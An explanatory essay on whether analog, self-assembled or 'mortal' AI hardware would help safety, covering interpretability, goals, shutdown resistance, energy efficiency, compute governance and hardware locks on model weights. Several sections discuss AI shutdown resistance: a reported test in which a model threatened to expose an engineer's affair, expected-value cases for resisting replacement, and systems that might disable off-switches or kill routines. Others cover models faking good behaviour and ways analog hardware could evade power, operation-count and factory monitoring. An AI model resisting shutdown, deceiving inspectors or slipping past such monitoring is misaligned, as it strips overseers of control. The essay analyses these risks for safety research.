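Some proposed hardware has no wiring diagram. In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) examine networks of nanowires. A manufacturer makes a network by putting a drop of liquid containing tiny wires onto an insulating surface, where the wires settle in a different tangle on every device. Electrical signals can then change the conductance where two wires cross, or break and reconnect a wire.

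A larger prediction system can use the tangle in such a device as a black box. Rager and Webster consider the unknown structure a major challenge for interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers. The devices they describe also need more working input and output connections. An inspector can measure only the signals that reach those connections, and their example network has about 160 million junctions.

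Rager and Webster answer the objection that researchers could simulate the network on an ordinary computer and inspect the simulation. They reply that large physical systems are often too difficult to simulate, and that even a perfect simulation would require new methods of interpretation. The first reply is more specific to this hardware, because digital neural networks are also difficult to understand from a complete description.

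Rager and Webster also think a digital computer could help with inspection. They expect nanowire networks to be trained the way other physical devices have been, with a digital computer calculating the adjustments. That computer could then serve as a reference for studying the physical network. But if its model were accurate enough to explain the network, it might also be accurate enough to replace the network.

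The hardware was at an early stage when Rager and Webster wrote about it. They knew of no training method that relied only on changing the wires and their junctions, and existing networks had mostly short-term memory. In the version they posted on LessWrong, they added that they knew of no active research on interpretability at the hardware level.

### The same access helps inspectors and thieves

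To inspect the weights of a machine that learned in place, a safety team would first have to measure its conductances. A thief would need the same measurements to copy the machine, but would not have to interpret them as the safety team would. If a designer left out the readout circuits to prevent copying, the safety team would also lose access to the weights.

The owners could guard the readout connection physically, for example by putting the port in a locked room that only two people together could open, so that software alone could not order a readout. But the team would need a digital computer to analyse the measurements, and that computer would then hold a list of the weights. During inspections, locks, staff and file deletion would protect the weights, and these could also protect a digital model on a disconnected computer. The analog machine would still have an advantage between inspections,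 when it could be online without a file for anyone to steal.

Another option is to reveal only part of what happens inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method that combines a layer's activations into a short list of numbers called a fingerprint. A layer may have 4,096 activations, but its fingerprint can have as few as two to 32 numbers. A verifier could detect the use of four-bit weights after two tokens by comparing the fingerprints with those from a trusted copy.

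The owners of a mortal machine have no trusted copy, but they could compare its current fingerprints with older ones from the same test questions. A large change would be a sign of drift, damage or unexpected learning. The owners still wouldn't know whether the machine had been safe in the first place, and they could miss a change that affected only information the fingerprints leave out.

An attacker may be able to recover every activation by repeating a partial readout. Suppose each fingerprint contains eight numbers, each a new random combination of the 4,096 activations. If the attacker could repeat the same input without noise, 512 fingerprints would give 4,096 equations, enough to work out every activation. The designer could prevent this by building fixed combinations into the chip, but then the safety team couldn't choose different ones when it needed to investigate something new.

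A developer could also inspect the machine thoroughly before release and then destroy the readout circuits, perhaps by burning out a fuse. If the machine later drifted or kept learning, the inspection would be out of date, and the owners could no longer see what had changed inside.

An analog model's owners could still ask it questions and judge its answers, which requires no access to the weights. But if a machine without readout circuits faked good behaviour, as models did in experiments that Ma and Forzani cite, they could not look for evidence of this in its weights or activations.

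## Does the hardware affect what an AI system wants?

If nobody can look inside a machine for signs that it is faking good behaviour, its safety depends heavily on whether its goals are acceptable. For safety purposes, an AI system has a goal if it keeps choosing actions that lead to the same outcome in many situations. Developers normally try to shape goals through training. Hardware could replace training for this purpose only if what the machine is made of influenced its goals.

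### The same function on different machines

There is an argument that hardware does not affect an AI system's goals. A system's behaviour depends on the function it computes, which is a rule that gives an output for every combination of inputs and stored memories. Two machines that compute the same function behave the same way in the same situations, so they pursue the same goals. If this is right, moving a harmful model from a digital chip to an analog one would not change its goals.

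The argument relies on medium independence, the claim that the same computation can take place in different materials. The philosopher John Haugeland introduced the term in 1985. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (Chirimuuta, 2026) illustrates it with Morse code. Only the difference in length between a dot and a dash matters, so an operator can send the same message, including a threat, with a lamp, a buzzer or marks in a notebook.

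The two-cell grid is medium independent in this way because a digital processor that multiplies and adds the same numbers gets the same answer. Larger analog chips match digital ones only approximately, but random errors don't push a system towards any particular goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom formalized the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its final goals are independent. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. If so, neither great intelligence nor the machine that produces it guarantees good intentions. However, the thesis concerns which goals are possible and doesn't show which ones a particular way of building AI would tend to produce.

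Even if the argument for medium independence is right, speed, energy use and ease of copying still depend on the material. Chirimuuta notes that nobody could build one of Charles Babbage's mechanical computers big and fast enough to run Microsoft Word. If a machine ran a dangerous model a million times slower, a plan that takes an hour would take 114 years. The model's goals would be the same, but people would have plenty of time to intervene.

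Hardware also affects which plans make sense. An agent that can't be copied has less to gain from seizing computers, for example, but its goal stays the same.

The argument also applies only to a finished function that someone moves to another machine. Two machines that learn in place may learn different functions, and the hardware may influence which learning method their designers choose. *The hardware is the software* (Laydevant, Wright and colleagues, 2023) argues that the strengths and limits of digital chips have shaped modern AI more than neuroscience has. For example, GPUs are very good at large matrix multiplications, so researchers have favoured networks that consist mostly of them.

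In the same paper, Laydevant and colleagues imagine aliens called Lasans, who evolved to think and communicate with laser light. Light can carry information over long distances using little energy, whereas the human brain spends nearly 35 times as much energy on communication as on computation. They wonder how communicating directly in its medium of thought would affect a Lasan's sense of self. But they expect that Lasan intelligence would have evolved for the same purpose as ours, to predict the future and move through a changing environment. In this story, the material affects how the Lasans think, but their purpose comes from evolution. An AI system's purpose comes from its designers and its training, so different hardware could give it an unfamiliar way of thinking without giving it better aims.

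### Do brain-like abilities need brain-like materials?

Chirimuuta thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what is possible in principle. She calls a system practically medium independent if it has a formal description that accounts for everything the system is known to do and that people could implement in a fundamentally different material with realistic resources. She argues that the brain probably fails this test because a brain that passed would have needed too many resources to evolve.

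Her argument starts from the disadvantages of ignoring a material's properties. Suppose someone uses a forearm to send signals. Each position carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but log₂ 16 = 4 bits if an observer can reliably distinguish 16 angles. However, the 16-angle code is more vulnerable to noise and is hard to transfer to a lamp that can only be on or off. A digital computer also needs energy to keep irrelevant properties from interfering with its calculations, for instance to run fans so that heat doesn't disturb its voltages.

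Brains run on about 17 watts, while a large computing cluster can draw about 2 megawatts, nearly 120,000 times as much. Chirimuuta infers that brains save energy by using processes their cells already carry out, including a great deal of chemistry. Neurons carry many chemical sensors, and much of the brain's signalling consists of local reactions that use little energy. Artificial neural networks at best roughly imitate the brain's electrical signals. She thinks that adding the chemistry to a digital simulation of a whole brain would take too much energy.

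Other philosophers disagree. Chirimuuta reports Zoe Drayson's reply that the properties of nerve tissue obviously affect how the brain processes information, but that a computation is a formal procedure and so does not inherently depend on any material. Gualtiero Piccinini points to the success of artificial networks as models of the visual system. Chirimuuta answers that a model can be useful even if it leaves out most of the brain, so its usefulness doesn't show that the brain itself follows a formal procedure. Neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail a model needs, and she cites a greatly simplified model of part of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. She leaves it to others to estimate how much energy a chemically realistic simulation would use.

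*Computation as Organisation* (2026) rejects the separation of software from hardware more completely. It defines computation as organized matter, so a computation lasts only as long as the matter stays organized that way.

If Chirimuuta is right that human-like general intelligence is infeasible on digital hardware, developers can't count on digital AI to acquire human understanding, or perhaps human sympathy, just by becoming more capable. But she allows that digital networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence, and a system with that kind of intelligence could still be dangerous.

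Her argument would not make analog chips safer either. She considers most existing analog computers practically medium independent too. In one mechanical device that performs integration, for example, a rigid plastic disc could replace the metal one without changing the result. She thinks human-like intelligence requires living cells, which analog and digital silicon chips both lack.

### Human-like drives in a brain-like design

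Neuromorphic, or brain-like, hardware can be digital, analog or a mixture. A digital chip, for example, can run a network whose artificial neurons fire in pulses. Analog chips don't have to be brain-like, since IBM's analog chip ran an ordinary image classifier. The silicon retina, an analog circuit that imitates the eye's response to light, is brain-like but has no goals.

In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) use "neuromorphic" to refer to a way of designing AI, not to a type of chip. A neuromorphic artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have the broad mental abilities of a person, and its designers would have reverse-engineered the essential computations of the human brain. Jilk and colleagues argue that it is appropriate to assume this kind of machine thinks like a person, because its designers could compare its behaviour with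 human behaviour and with what is known about the brain. AI researchers often warn against making that assumption about machines.

They also dispute the orthogonality thesis for such systems. Children have basic drives, such as hunger, curiosity and a desire for company, before they have concepts to describe them. These drives influence what children pay attention to and therefore what they learn. If a brain-like AI needed similar drives to become intelligent, its designers couldn't attach any goal they liked to a finished intelligence. Jilk and colleagues suggest building in drives to care for others, belong to a group and cooperate, and then letting the system develop among people who set a good example.

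Another of their suggestions is satiation, which makes each further success less rewarding. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Suppose instead that its first paperclip is worth 1 unit of reward, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on:

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2

After ten paperclips, the system has 1.998 of the 2 units of reward it can get, so it has little reason to build a factory. It might still use a lot of resources to guard the ten it has or to check its count. A programmer can write this reward rule for any computer.

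Human drives are an imperfect model for safety, because people also want status and revenge. Many people who took part in slavery and genocide had normal social instincts. People cooperate partly because no individual is much more powerful than everyone else combined, and a superintelligent machine might not face that limit.

Designers could also copy the brain's ability to learn without copying its drives. *Two subsystems*, a post in the series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which makes up more than 90 per cent of it and learns from scratch, and a Steering Subsystem. If the drives come from the Steering Subsystem, a laboratory could reproduce only the Learning Subsystem and connect it to different rewards.

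Even if an AI system had a faithful copy of a human social drive, what it ended up wanting would also depend on the people around it. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* gives the example of a person who becomes proud of an encyclopedic knowledge of Disney princesses, either because admired older children at school like them or because the person loves the films. The post treats transferring human social drives to AGI as a matter of source code, so even this proposal for human-like motives is about software.

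### Machines that have to keep themselves going

*Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that expectations about the safety of AGI should draw more on animals and people, the only general intelligences that exist. Eric Drexler objects to the assumption that capable AI systems must resemble animals. Animals evolved through a struggle for survival and AI systems did not, so AI systems could be like us, he writes, but don't have to be.

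Ororbia and Friston propose AI systems that, like us, act to preserve themselves. They trace the behaviour of a mortal computer to "a primal impetus to preserve its identity", and they criticize the usual view of AI as a tool. In the simplest version of their design, a sensor measures some condition of the machine, a comparator checks it against a target, and a mechanism corrects any difference. For example, if the main battery runs low, the machine draws power from a reserve. A more advanced version predicts problems and acts before they occur.

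This could make a machine resist shutdown without any hostility towards people. Suppose its target is a battery charge of at least 40 per cent. A technician who disconnects the charger lowers the charge just as a broken cable would, so the machine tries to correct both. If it can predict that the technician comes on Fridays, it may store extra charge on Thursday. A thermostat also maintains a target, but it is harmless because it can only turn the heating on and off. Ororbia and Friston want systems that model their surroundings well and have enough possible responses to deal with whatever disturbs them, and the surroundings of a machine in a laboratory include the people who might switch it off.

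AI systems may resist shutdown even if nobody builds in a survival drive. In Zhao's interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025), Hinton explains that a useful agent has to set intermediate goals. Someone who wants to travel to America first has to reach an airport, and an agent has to stay in existence to achieve almost anything. He describes a test in which an AI system learned from emails that an engineer might turn it off and was apparently having an affair. The system threatened to reveal the affair, even though it was not a self-maintaining machine of the kind Ororbia and Friston propose.

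A built-in survival drive could still make matters worse. Suppose that an agent values a completed task at 10 points and has a 90 per cent chance of completing it. Its owner wants to replace it with a newer agent that has a 95 per cent chance. If the first agent cares only about the task, it should accept the replacement:

- Stay on: 0.90 × 10 = 9 points
- Be replaced: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points

If the agent also values its own survival at 5 points, staying on is worth 14 points and replacement is still worth 9.5. The agent then has a reason to resist replacement, even though resisting makes the task less likely to succeed.

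*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, proposes a legal entity that would hold property and face penalties on behalf of its AI instances, the separate running copies of a model. The paper recognizes that an instance might still resist shutdown because it cares about its own survival. A mortal machine has no backup. That finality makes mortal hardware attractive as a safeguard, but it may also give a machine that values survival a stronger reason to resist shutdown.

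The designer might try to include a signal that makes the machine destroy itself. Ororbia and Friston mention routines that could delete parts of a mortal computer in response to an outside signal, similar to apoptosis, the process by which a cell in the body destroys itself. The designer might extend this to the whole machine. But a system that repairs and reorganizes itself might also remove the routine, much as cancer cells often evade apoptosis. Ororbia and Friston also acknowledge that, on some views, a mortal computer would have moral status, which might give people ethical reasons not to send the signal.

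### Could vulnerability lead to care?

Some researchers expect a fragile machine to care more about others. According to *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that machines that keep a "virtual body" within safe limits would gain a form of vulnerability and might come to show empathy. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, explain how this might happen in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025).

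Their agents are mortal in a different sense from Hinton's. An agent is mortal if it can enter a state from which it can never recover, such as a robot with no power and nobody to recharge it. To avoid such states for as long as possible, it should keep many options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure these options by empowerment, the agent's ability to influence the variety of its future states. In a simple world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about:

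- A working robot that can bring about eight outcomes has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment.
- A dead robot has only one possible outcome, so it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose two robots can repair each other. If one breaks down alone, it permanently falls to zero options, but if the other is working, it can get all eight back. Each therefore has a reason to keep the other in good condition. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents to learn this as they plan further ahead. They also suggest that an agent may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, because it can predict them almost as well as its own body. Such an agent would help people because its survival was connected to theirs.

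This is the best reply to the worry about self-maintenance because, if it succeeded, the survival drive itself would give a system reason to care about others. It works well for agents that need each other, but in the example, a robot that learned to repair itself would lose its reason to protect its partner. Hinton's main fear is that AI will no longer need people once it becomes smarter than they are. A person holding an off-switch also reduces the robot's options, so the same drive could lead it to disable the switch.

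Christov-Moore and colleagues recognize that agents may restrict others for short-term gain, but argue that this often backfires over longer periods because cooperation usually opens up more possibilities for everyone. That tendency is not a sufficient safeguard against a system that could do irreversible harm the first time it decides that restricting others is worthwhile. The paper outlines a framework for studying the idea with reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, so researchers can test it in simulations. The vulnerability it describes therefore doesn't have to come from analog circuits or living tissue.

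### Hinton's maternal proposal

Hinton wants AI systems to care about people even when the systems don't need people. He told Zhao that a baby controlling its mother is the only example he knows of a much less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Evolution made this possible by giving mothers strong instincts. A mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for looking after it, and she cares about it. Hinton proposes that developers build superintelligent AI with similar instincts, so that it cares more about people than about itself.

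A system that meets the last condition is the opposite of a machine whose basic purpose is to persist. In the example of the agent and its replacement, a maternal system might value its own survival at 5 points, but it would accept shutdown if it valued the benefit to people at more than 5.

Hinton also considers what would happen if the system could rewrite its own code. He says most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off, even if it made their lives easier, because they know the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would likewise not want to remove its concern for them, because it would see that doing so would harm them. He hopes that if one system nevertheless turned against people, the other "AI mothers" could control it.

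The same reasoning applies to a mistaken instinct. If developers accidentally built an AI that wanted people to be calm instead of well, it might sedate them, and it would resist any correction that made it value calm less. Developers would therefore have to get the instinct right before the system became powerful enough to resist them. Hinton doesn't explain how to build such an instinct. He had held the view for only a few months, had not read all the earlier work, and stressed that everyone was guessing.

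His other remarks in the interview also concern goals rather than hardware. He recommends selecting training data more carefully, and compares training on some of today's material to teaching a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but he doesn't expect better data to solve the whole problem. He also suggests that countries could share methods for keeping AI from wanting to take over without revealing how their most capable systems work.

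Hinton's proposal requires only that an AI reliably put people first, not that it feel what a mother feels. A strict critic of medium independence might doubt that silicon could reproduce the effects of a mother's hormones, because hormones are chemical, but the proposal doesn't require that. If developers found a way to make an AI reliably put people first, digital hardware would have an advantage, because they could copy the tested weights exactly to every machine.

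## Could frontier AI run on analog hardware, and would that help oversight?

A developer who moved to mortal hardware would no longer be able to copy its models exactly. So far, nobody could move frontier AI to such hardware. Analog machines run small neural networks well and larger ones with difficulty, and nobody has trained a frontier model on one. The safety argument depends mainly on training, because a model's knowledge is tied to a machine's circuits only if the model was trained on that machine.

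### Running a trained model

Most experiments on real analog chips have used networks with millions of weights, whereas a large language model may have a trillion. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a 2023 IBM experiment that stored 45 million weights in more than 140 million memory devices. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* describes a small language model on a single chip. The model reuses its 7.1 million weights across 12 layers, and its average score on seven language tasks was 1.8 per cent below the digital version's. Feng and colleagues ran a far larger model, Llama-3-8B, but it lost much of its accuracy in mathematics.

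Storage space has been one obstacle. IBM's speech chip holds about 66,000 weights per square millimetre, and at that density a trillion weights would cover 15 square metres of chip. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype from IBM and the memory maker Micron that stacks its cells in layers, as the flash memory in a solid-state drive does. It fits 4.8 million weights into a square millimetre, so a trillion would need about 0.2 square metres, or roughly 260 chips the size of a large GPU. An image network with 11 million weights labelled 95.96 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly on this chip, compared with 96.39 per cent in software. But the chip reads one layer of cells at a time, so adding layers doesn't make it calculate faster.

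In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta (2026) simulated how a larger language model, Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights, would perform one day after being loaded onto analog grids. Its average score on four sets of test questions fell from 74.4 per cent to 27.0, close to random guessing. When they changed how the grids represented the same calculation, the score recovered to 72.2 per cent. The method worked less well for smaller language models.

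Much of the difficulty comes from the converters that turn currents into digital numbers. A six-bit converter can output only 64 values. If the currents go up to 64 microamps, those values are about 1 microamp apart, and currents of 4 and 4.4 microamps both come out as 4. Karfakis and Gupta mix the outputs mathematically to spread a few large values over many channels, then reverse the mixing on digital circuits. In one type of layer, this made the peaks about four times smaller relative to typical values. If the range were 16 microamps instead of 64, the values would be 0.25 microamps apart, and the same two currents would come out as 4 and 4.5.

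A more precise converter would also help, but it takes up more space and uses more energy. *What is next for LLMs?*, a review of chips that compute with light, reports that converters occupied more than half the area of some designs. Drift looks more manageable. The ALBERT model lost roughly 5 per cent of its accuracy over 30 days, and recalibration cut the loss to less than 1 per cent.

These systems still rely on digital circuits. Karfakis and Gupta used them for the first and last layers and for attention, the step in which a language model computes how much each earlier word matters for the next one. Attention multiplies numbers that change with every word, so a grid of fixed weights is of little use for it. Williams, Jin and Papp have carried out an attention operation with light in a resonator, and they are exploring whether a language model can use this method to generate text.

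### How much energy has analog hardware saved?

Karfakis and Gupta cite studies projecting that analog systems could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, for models that fit on the chips. The figures for actual hardware are much less impressive, particularly for optical processors. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built an optical processor with nine inputs and three outputs, described in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*. The processor recognized 98.1 per cent of handwritten digits but only 72.0 per cent of a sample of 400 CIFAR-10 photographs. The table combines the team's efficiency figures with those that Narayanan and colleagues give for electronic chips.

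| Hardware | Trillions of operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Optical processor (projected power use) | 0.022 |
| Hybrid of optics and electronics | about 0.82 |
| IBM and Micron's flash prototype | up to 4.2 |
| Nvidia H200 GPU | about 5.65 |
| Four earlier analog electronic chips | 5.2 to 20.7 |

The best analog chip in the table is less than four times as efficient as the GPU, but the comparison is rough. The GPU's figure is Nvidia's maximum and assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, while the analog figures mostly cover the grids and the circuits around them, not a complete computer. A GPU also falls well short of its maximum when it serves few users at a time, because moving the weights can then use more energy than the arithmetic. Analog hardware avoids moving the weights, which may explain part of the gap between the projections and the table.

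Larger grids should also use less energy per multiplication. Converters and amplifiers use most of the energy in the optical processor, and their number grows with the number of inputs plus outputs, while the number of multiplications grows with inputs times outputs. The 9-by-3 processor does 27 multiplications with 12 input and output channels, or 2.25 per channel. A 32-by-32 processor would do 1,024 with 64 channels, or 16 per channel.

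### Training on analog hardware

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ways to train devices that compute through their own physics and found none that had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) still describes it as an open problem to make analog training work for many kinds of model.

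Training tolerates less imprecision than running a model because it depends on very small changes to the weights. Li and colleagues simulated cells with 100 conductance steps. If a weight can range from −1 to 1, each step is 0.02, so the chip can't store an adjustment of 0.001. They added up the small adjustments in digital memory and changed the cell once the total reached a full step, which takes 20 adjustments of that size. In a simulation without input noise, a model with about a billion weights answered 24 per cent of the test questions exactly right when trained this way, and none when trained without the digital memory.

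Other methods also use a digital computer for part of the work. In physics-aware training, the physical device produces the answers, and a digital model of the device calculates how to adjust the weights. The digital model can be imperfect as long as its adjustments point in roughly the right direction. Momeni and colleagues report successes with optical, mechanical and electronic devices, but the one example whose size they give had only 10,000 adjustable parameters.

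Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, worked on a much larger scale. Their method multiplies the error in a network's output by a fixed table of random numbers and sends the results to many layers at once, whereas backpropagation goes through the layers one at a time. At first these random signals are of little help in adjusting the weights, but the weights gradually settle into an arrangement that makes the signals useful. A laser beam does the multiplication by passing through a material that scatters it randomly.

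The team trained a language model with 1.07 billion weights, about 330 million of which received the optical signal directly. Training took about 20 hours, compared with 2 hours for backpropagation, even though the team limited the model to 24 tokens of text at a time. The method did better on a climate-prediction task with much larger inputs, with results comparable to those of backpropagation. In a separate speed test, it was slightly faster on the largest network, taking 13.09 milliseconds per example compared with 13.39.

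This system would not be mortal, because its trained weights are ordinary digital numbers and light only helps to calculate the adjustments to them. Engineers are also trying to make analog chips more interchangeable. Karfakis and Gupta's method prepares standard digital models for analog chips without retraining. Meyer and colleagues prepared their networks for the typical noise of their hardware rather than the flaws of one chip, so that the networks could move between devices. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) found that language models they had adapted to analog noise could also run on low-precision digital hardware. If this work succeeds, analog hardware could save energy without protecting models against copying.

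### What a tenfold energy saving would do

The computation a site can do each second is its power divided by the energy per operation. Suppose that a 100-megawatt data centre uses digital chips that perform 5 trillion operations per joule, and that analog chips could perform 50 trillion:

- Digital, 100 megawatts: 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second
- Analog, 10 megawatts: 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second
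- Analog, 100 megawatts: 5 × 10²¹ operations per second

If analog chips made the whole site ten times as energy-efficient, the owner could do the same work with a tenth of the electricity, or ten times the work with the same electricity. If the chips did only the work that uses 80 per cent of the energy, the site would need 0.8 ÷ 10 + 0.2 = 0.28 of its original power, a reduction by a factor of about 3.6.

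Competition would push developers to use more computation, at least until they ran out of money for chips. With ten times the computation, a company could run ten times as many AI agents or let each one spend ten times as long on a problem, which often improves its answers. Momeni and colleagues present larger models as a goal of the field, and ask whether physical neural networks could be used to train models 1,000 times larger than those of 2024 and to run them privately on phones. The filters and monitors on a company's own servers would not cover a model running on a phone.

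### Watching power and counting operations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to oversee AI through its hardware, lists three reasons why governments have focused on computation. Large training runs use a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and operations can be counted. More efficient analog hardware could weaken all three reasons.

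If analog hardware used less energy, AI training would be harder to detect by monitoring power. Training BLOOM, an openly available language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. Hardware that could train it in the same time with a tenth of the energy would draw 15 kilowatts, about as much as two home chargers for electric cars. Frontier training would still draw a noticeable amount of power, but an inspector looking for 10-megawatt sites would have to check many more ordinary buildings than one looking for 100-megawatt sites. Ansari notes that power use alone already can't distinguish AI training from, for example, climate simulation, and that nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

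Operation counts have a different problem, which is that they don't capture analog computation. As Ansari explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers in the format that digital computers use for scientific work. A digital chip would need two multiplications and one addition to get the same answer as the two-cell grid, but the grid performs no floating-point operations.

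A regulator could count the equivalent digital operations for a grid like this. One use of a 256 by 256 grid replaces 65,536 multiplications and 65,280 additions, or about 131,000 operations. The converters are digital, so a chip could count how often it used each grid. The regulator would still have to decide whether a three- or four-bit multiplication should count as much as a 16-bit one.

Other devices don't do any arithmetic that a regulator could count. Momeni and colleagues describe "broken-isomorphism" systems, in which engineers train whatever transformation the material performs rather than making it imitate a digital network's steps. Rager and Webster compared how many operations two kinds of network needed to recognize handwritten digits, and estimated about 10 floating-point operations for each operation of a brain-like network. They warn that the ratio could differ for other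 tasks. If a brain-like machine used 2 × 10²⁴ of its own operations in training, a ratio of 10 would put it at twice the EU threshold, but a ratio of 3 would put it well below.

Counting every physical operation could be just as misleading. The optical unit that Wang and colleagues used can perform 1,500 trillion operations per second on less than 30 watts. About 211 of these units could perform more than 10²⁵ operations in a year while drawing a little over 6 kilowatts. But all those operations would be multiplications by fixed random numbers, which can't produce a frontier model without a great deal of digital computation.

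For now, the EU threshold works as well for models that run on analog hardware as for digital ones, because developers train both on digital chips. Analog hardware would first make trained models cheaper to run, which the threshold doesn't measure. Better algorithms and better digital chips are already weakening these forms of oversight, so analog hardware would add to an existing problem.

### Factories and time

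The third kind of oversight depends on there being few chipmakers. Three companies, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, dominate production of the most advanced processors, and Ansari reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Analog chips may not need those factories. The IBM and Micron prototype uses 14-nanometre circuits, and Narayanan and colleagues list analog chips with 40- and 65-nanometre circuits, which come from older production lines. Governments that control only the most advanced factories could therefore miss analog chips.

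Rager and Webster worry about nanowire networks, which assemble themselves and so might not need the clean rooms and precise equipment of a chip factory. If companies sold kits for making them, first to researchers and later to hobbyists, governments would find it much harder to monitor who was building AI hardware. But nobody has shown that a nanowire network could run anything like a modern language model.

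More practical designs need specialized factories. The IBM and Micron prototype required a custom flash-memory wafer and about 3,000 tiny copper connections to carry signals between the wafer and the processor. A government could license the factories that make such parts. It could also require usage counters in the first commercial chips, which would be easier than adding them to millions of chips already in use.

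Slow adoption of analog chips may leave enough time to develop and deploy counters for them. In a debate reported in Physics World's *Are neuromorphic systems the future of high-performance computing?*, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said the analog electronics for brain-like computers were very difficult to build and integrate. He expected them to serve as accelerators for particular tasks, for example in augmented-reality glasses. Ansari cites an estimate that counters for ordinary AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If analog counters took as long, regulators would need to start five and a half to eight years before analog chips became important.

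### Who would have to adopt it?

Mortal hardware would make a company's AI system harder to steal even if no other company used it. But protecting the public from AI systems that copy themselves would require almost every frontier developer to switch. If nine of ten switched, the tenth developer's digital model could still spread as a file.

The tenth developer would probably also have the best model. It could use backpropagation and pool what thousands of copies learned, and if Hinton is right that digital systems learn better, its lead would grow. It could also correct every copy at once and distil the other nine systems into its own. The other nine would use less energy, but the tenth could save much of that energy too by training its model digitally and loading it onto ordinary analog chips.

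Governments could try to remove this advantage by prohibiting large-scale training on digital hardware. To enforce the ban, they would have to find the data centres, monitor what the chips were doing and stop any developer that broke the rules. A government with that much control over digital chips could instead require safety tests or limit model size directly, without making developers abandon digital hardware.

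## Can a digital model be tied to one machine?

A company can keep its digital chips and still make its AI system harder to steal by using a hardware lock, which makes a model's weights useless, or much less useful, on unauthorized machines. The owner keeps a readable original and gives each machine a version that works properly only on that machine. A safety team can still examine, test and correct the original, which it couldn't do with an analog machine that learned in place and has no readout circuits.

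*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes three ways to tie weights to hardware. A protected area of a chip can decrypt the weights and run the model, a chip's random manufacturing variations can provide the key, or a factory can build the weights permanently into the circuit. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) also tried cheaper methods that work on ordinary chips. Their soft locks make a model slow or inaccurate on the wrong machine, and their hard locks scramble its weights so that it does no better than guessing.

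### Soft locks

AI chips support different shortcuts. Some run faster on pruned models, in which the weights closest to zero have been removed so that the chip can skip those multiplications. Others run faster on quantized models, whose weights have fewer digits. Someone who steals a large model will often need a shortcut to run it on a cheaper computer. A soft lock is a way of training the model so that the wrong shortcut ruins it.

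For pruning, Clifford and colleagues add a second term to the error that training tries to reduce:

L = ℓ(f(x, p₁), y) + λ × (ε − ℓ(f(x, p₂), y))²

- x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
- p₁ is the share of weights that the authorized machine removes, and p₂ is the share that an unauthorized machine removes. f(x, p) is the network's answer after it has lost the share p.
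- ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is −ln q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
- ε is the error that the designers want on unauthorized machines, and λ sets how much this aim counts compared with accuracy on authorized ones. The team used ε = 5 and λ = 1.

Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 in its authorized form and 0.8 after unauthorized pruning. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. The pruned network's error is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, so the second term is (5 − 0.22)² ≈ 22.8. The easiest way to reduce the total is to make the pruned network worse. The second term reaches zero when that network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.007 (e⁻⁵). The first term keeps the authorized version accurate.

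The table shows how some of the locked models performed in the authorized form and in the form that an unauthorized machine would use.

| What the unauthorized machine does | Task | Authorized accuracy | Unauthorized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 5% of the weights | CIFAR-10 photographs | 89% | 22% |
| Removes 25% of the weights | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 10% |
| Removes 25% of the weights | Judging whether a film review is positive | 93% | 50% |
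| Uses 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers | Labelling photographs | 90% | 25% |
| Uses a different 8-bit format | Labelling photographs | 47% | 41% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of picture, and about 50 per cent on the film reviews, so the lock worked very well in those two cases. It failed in the last row because the two number formats were too similar for training to ruin the model in one without ruining it in the other, and the authorized version lost 41 points. The team simulated the number formats in software, so these figures compare forms of a model, not separate physical machines.

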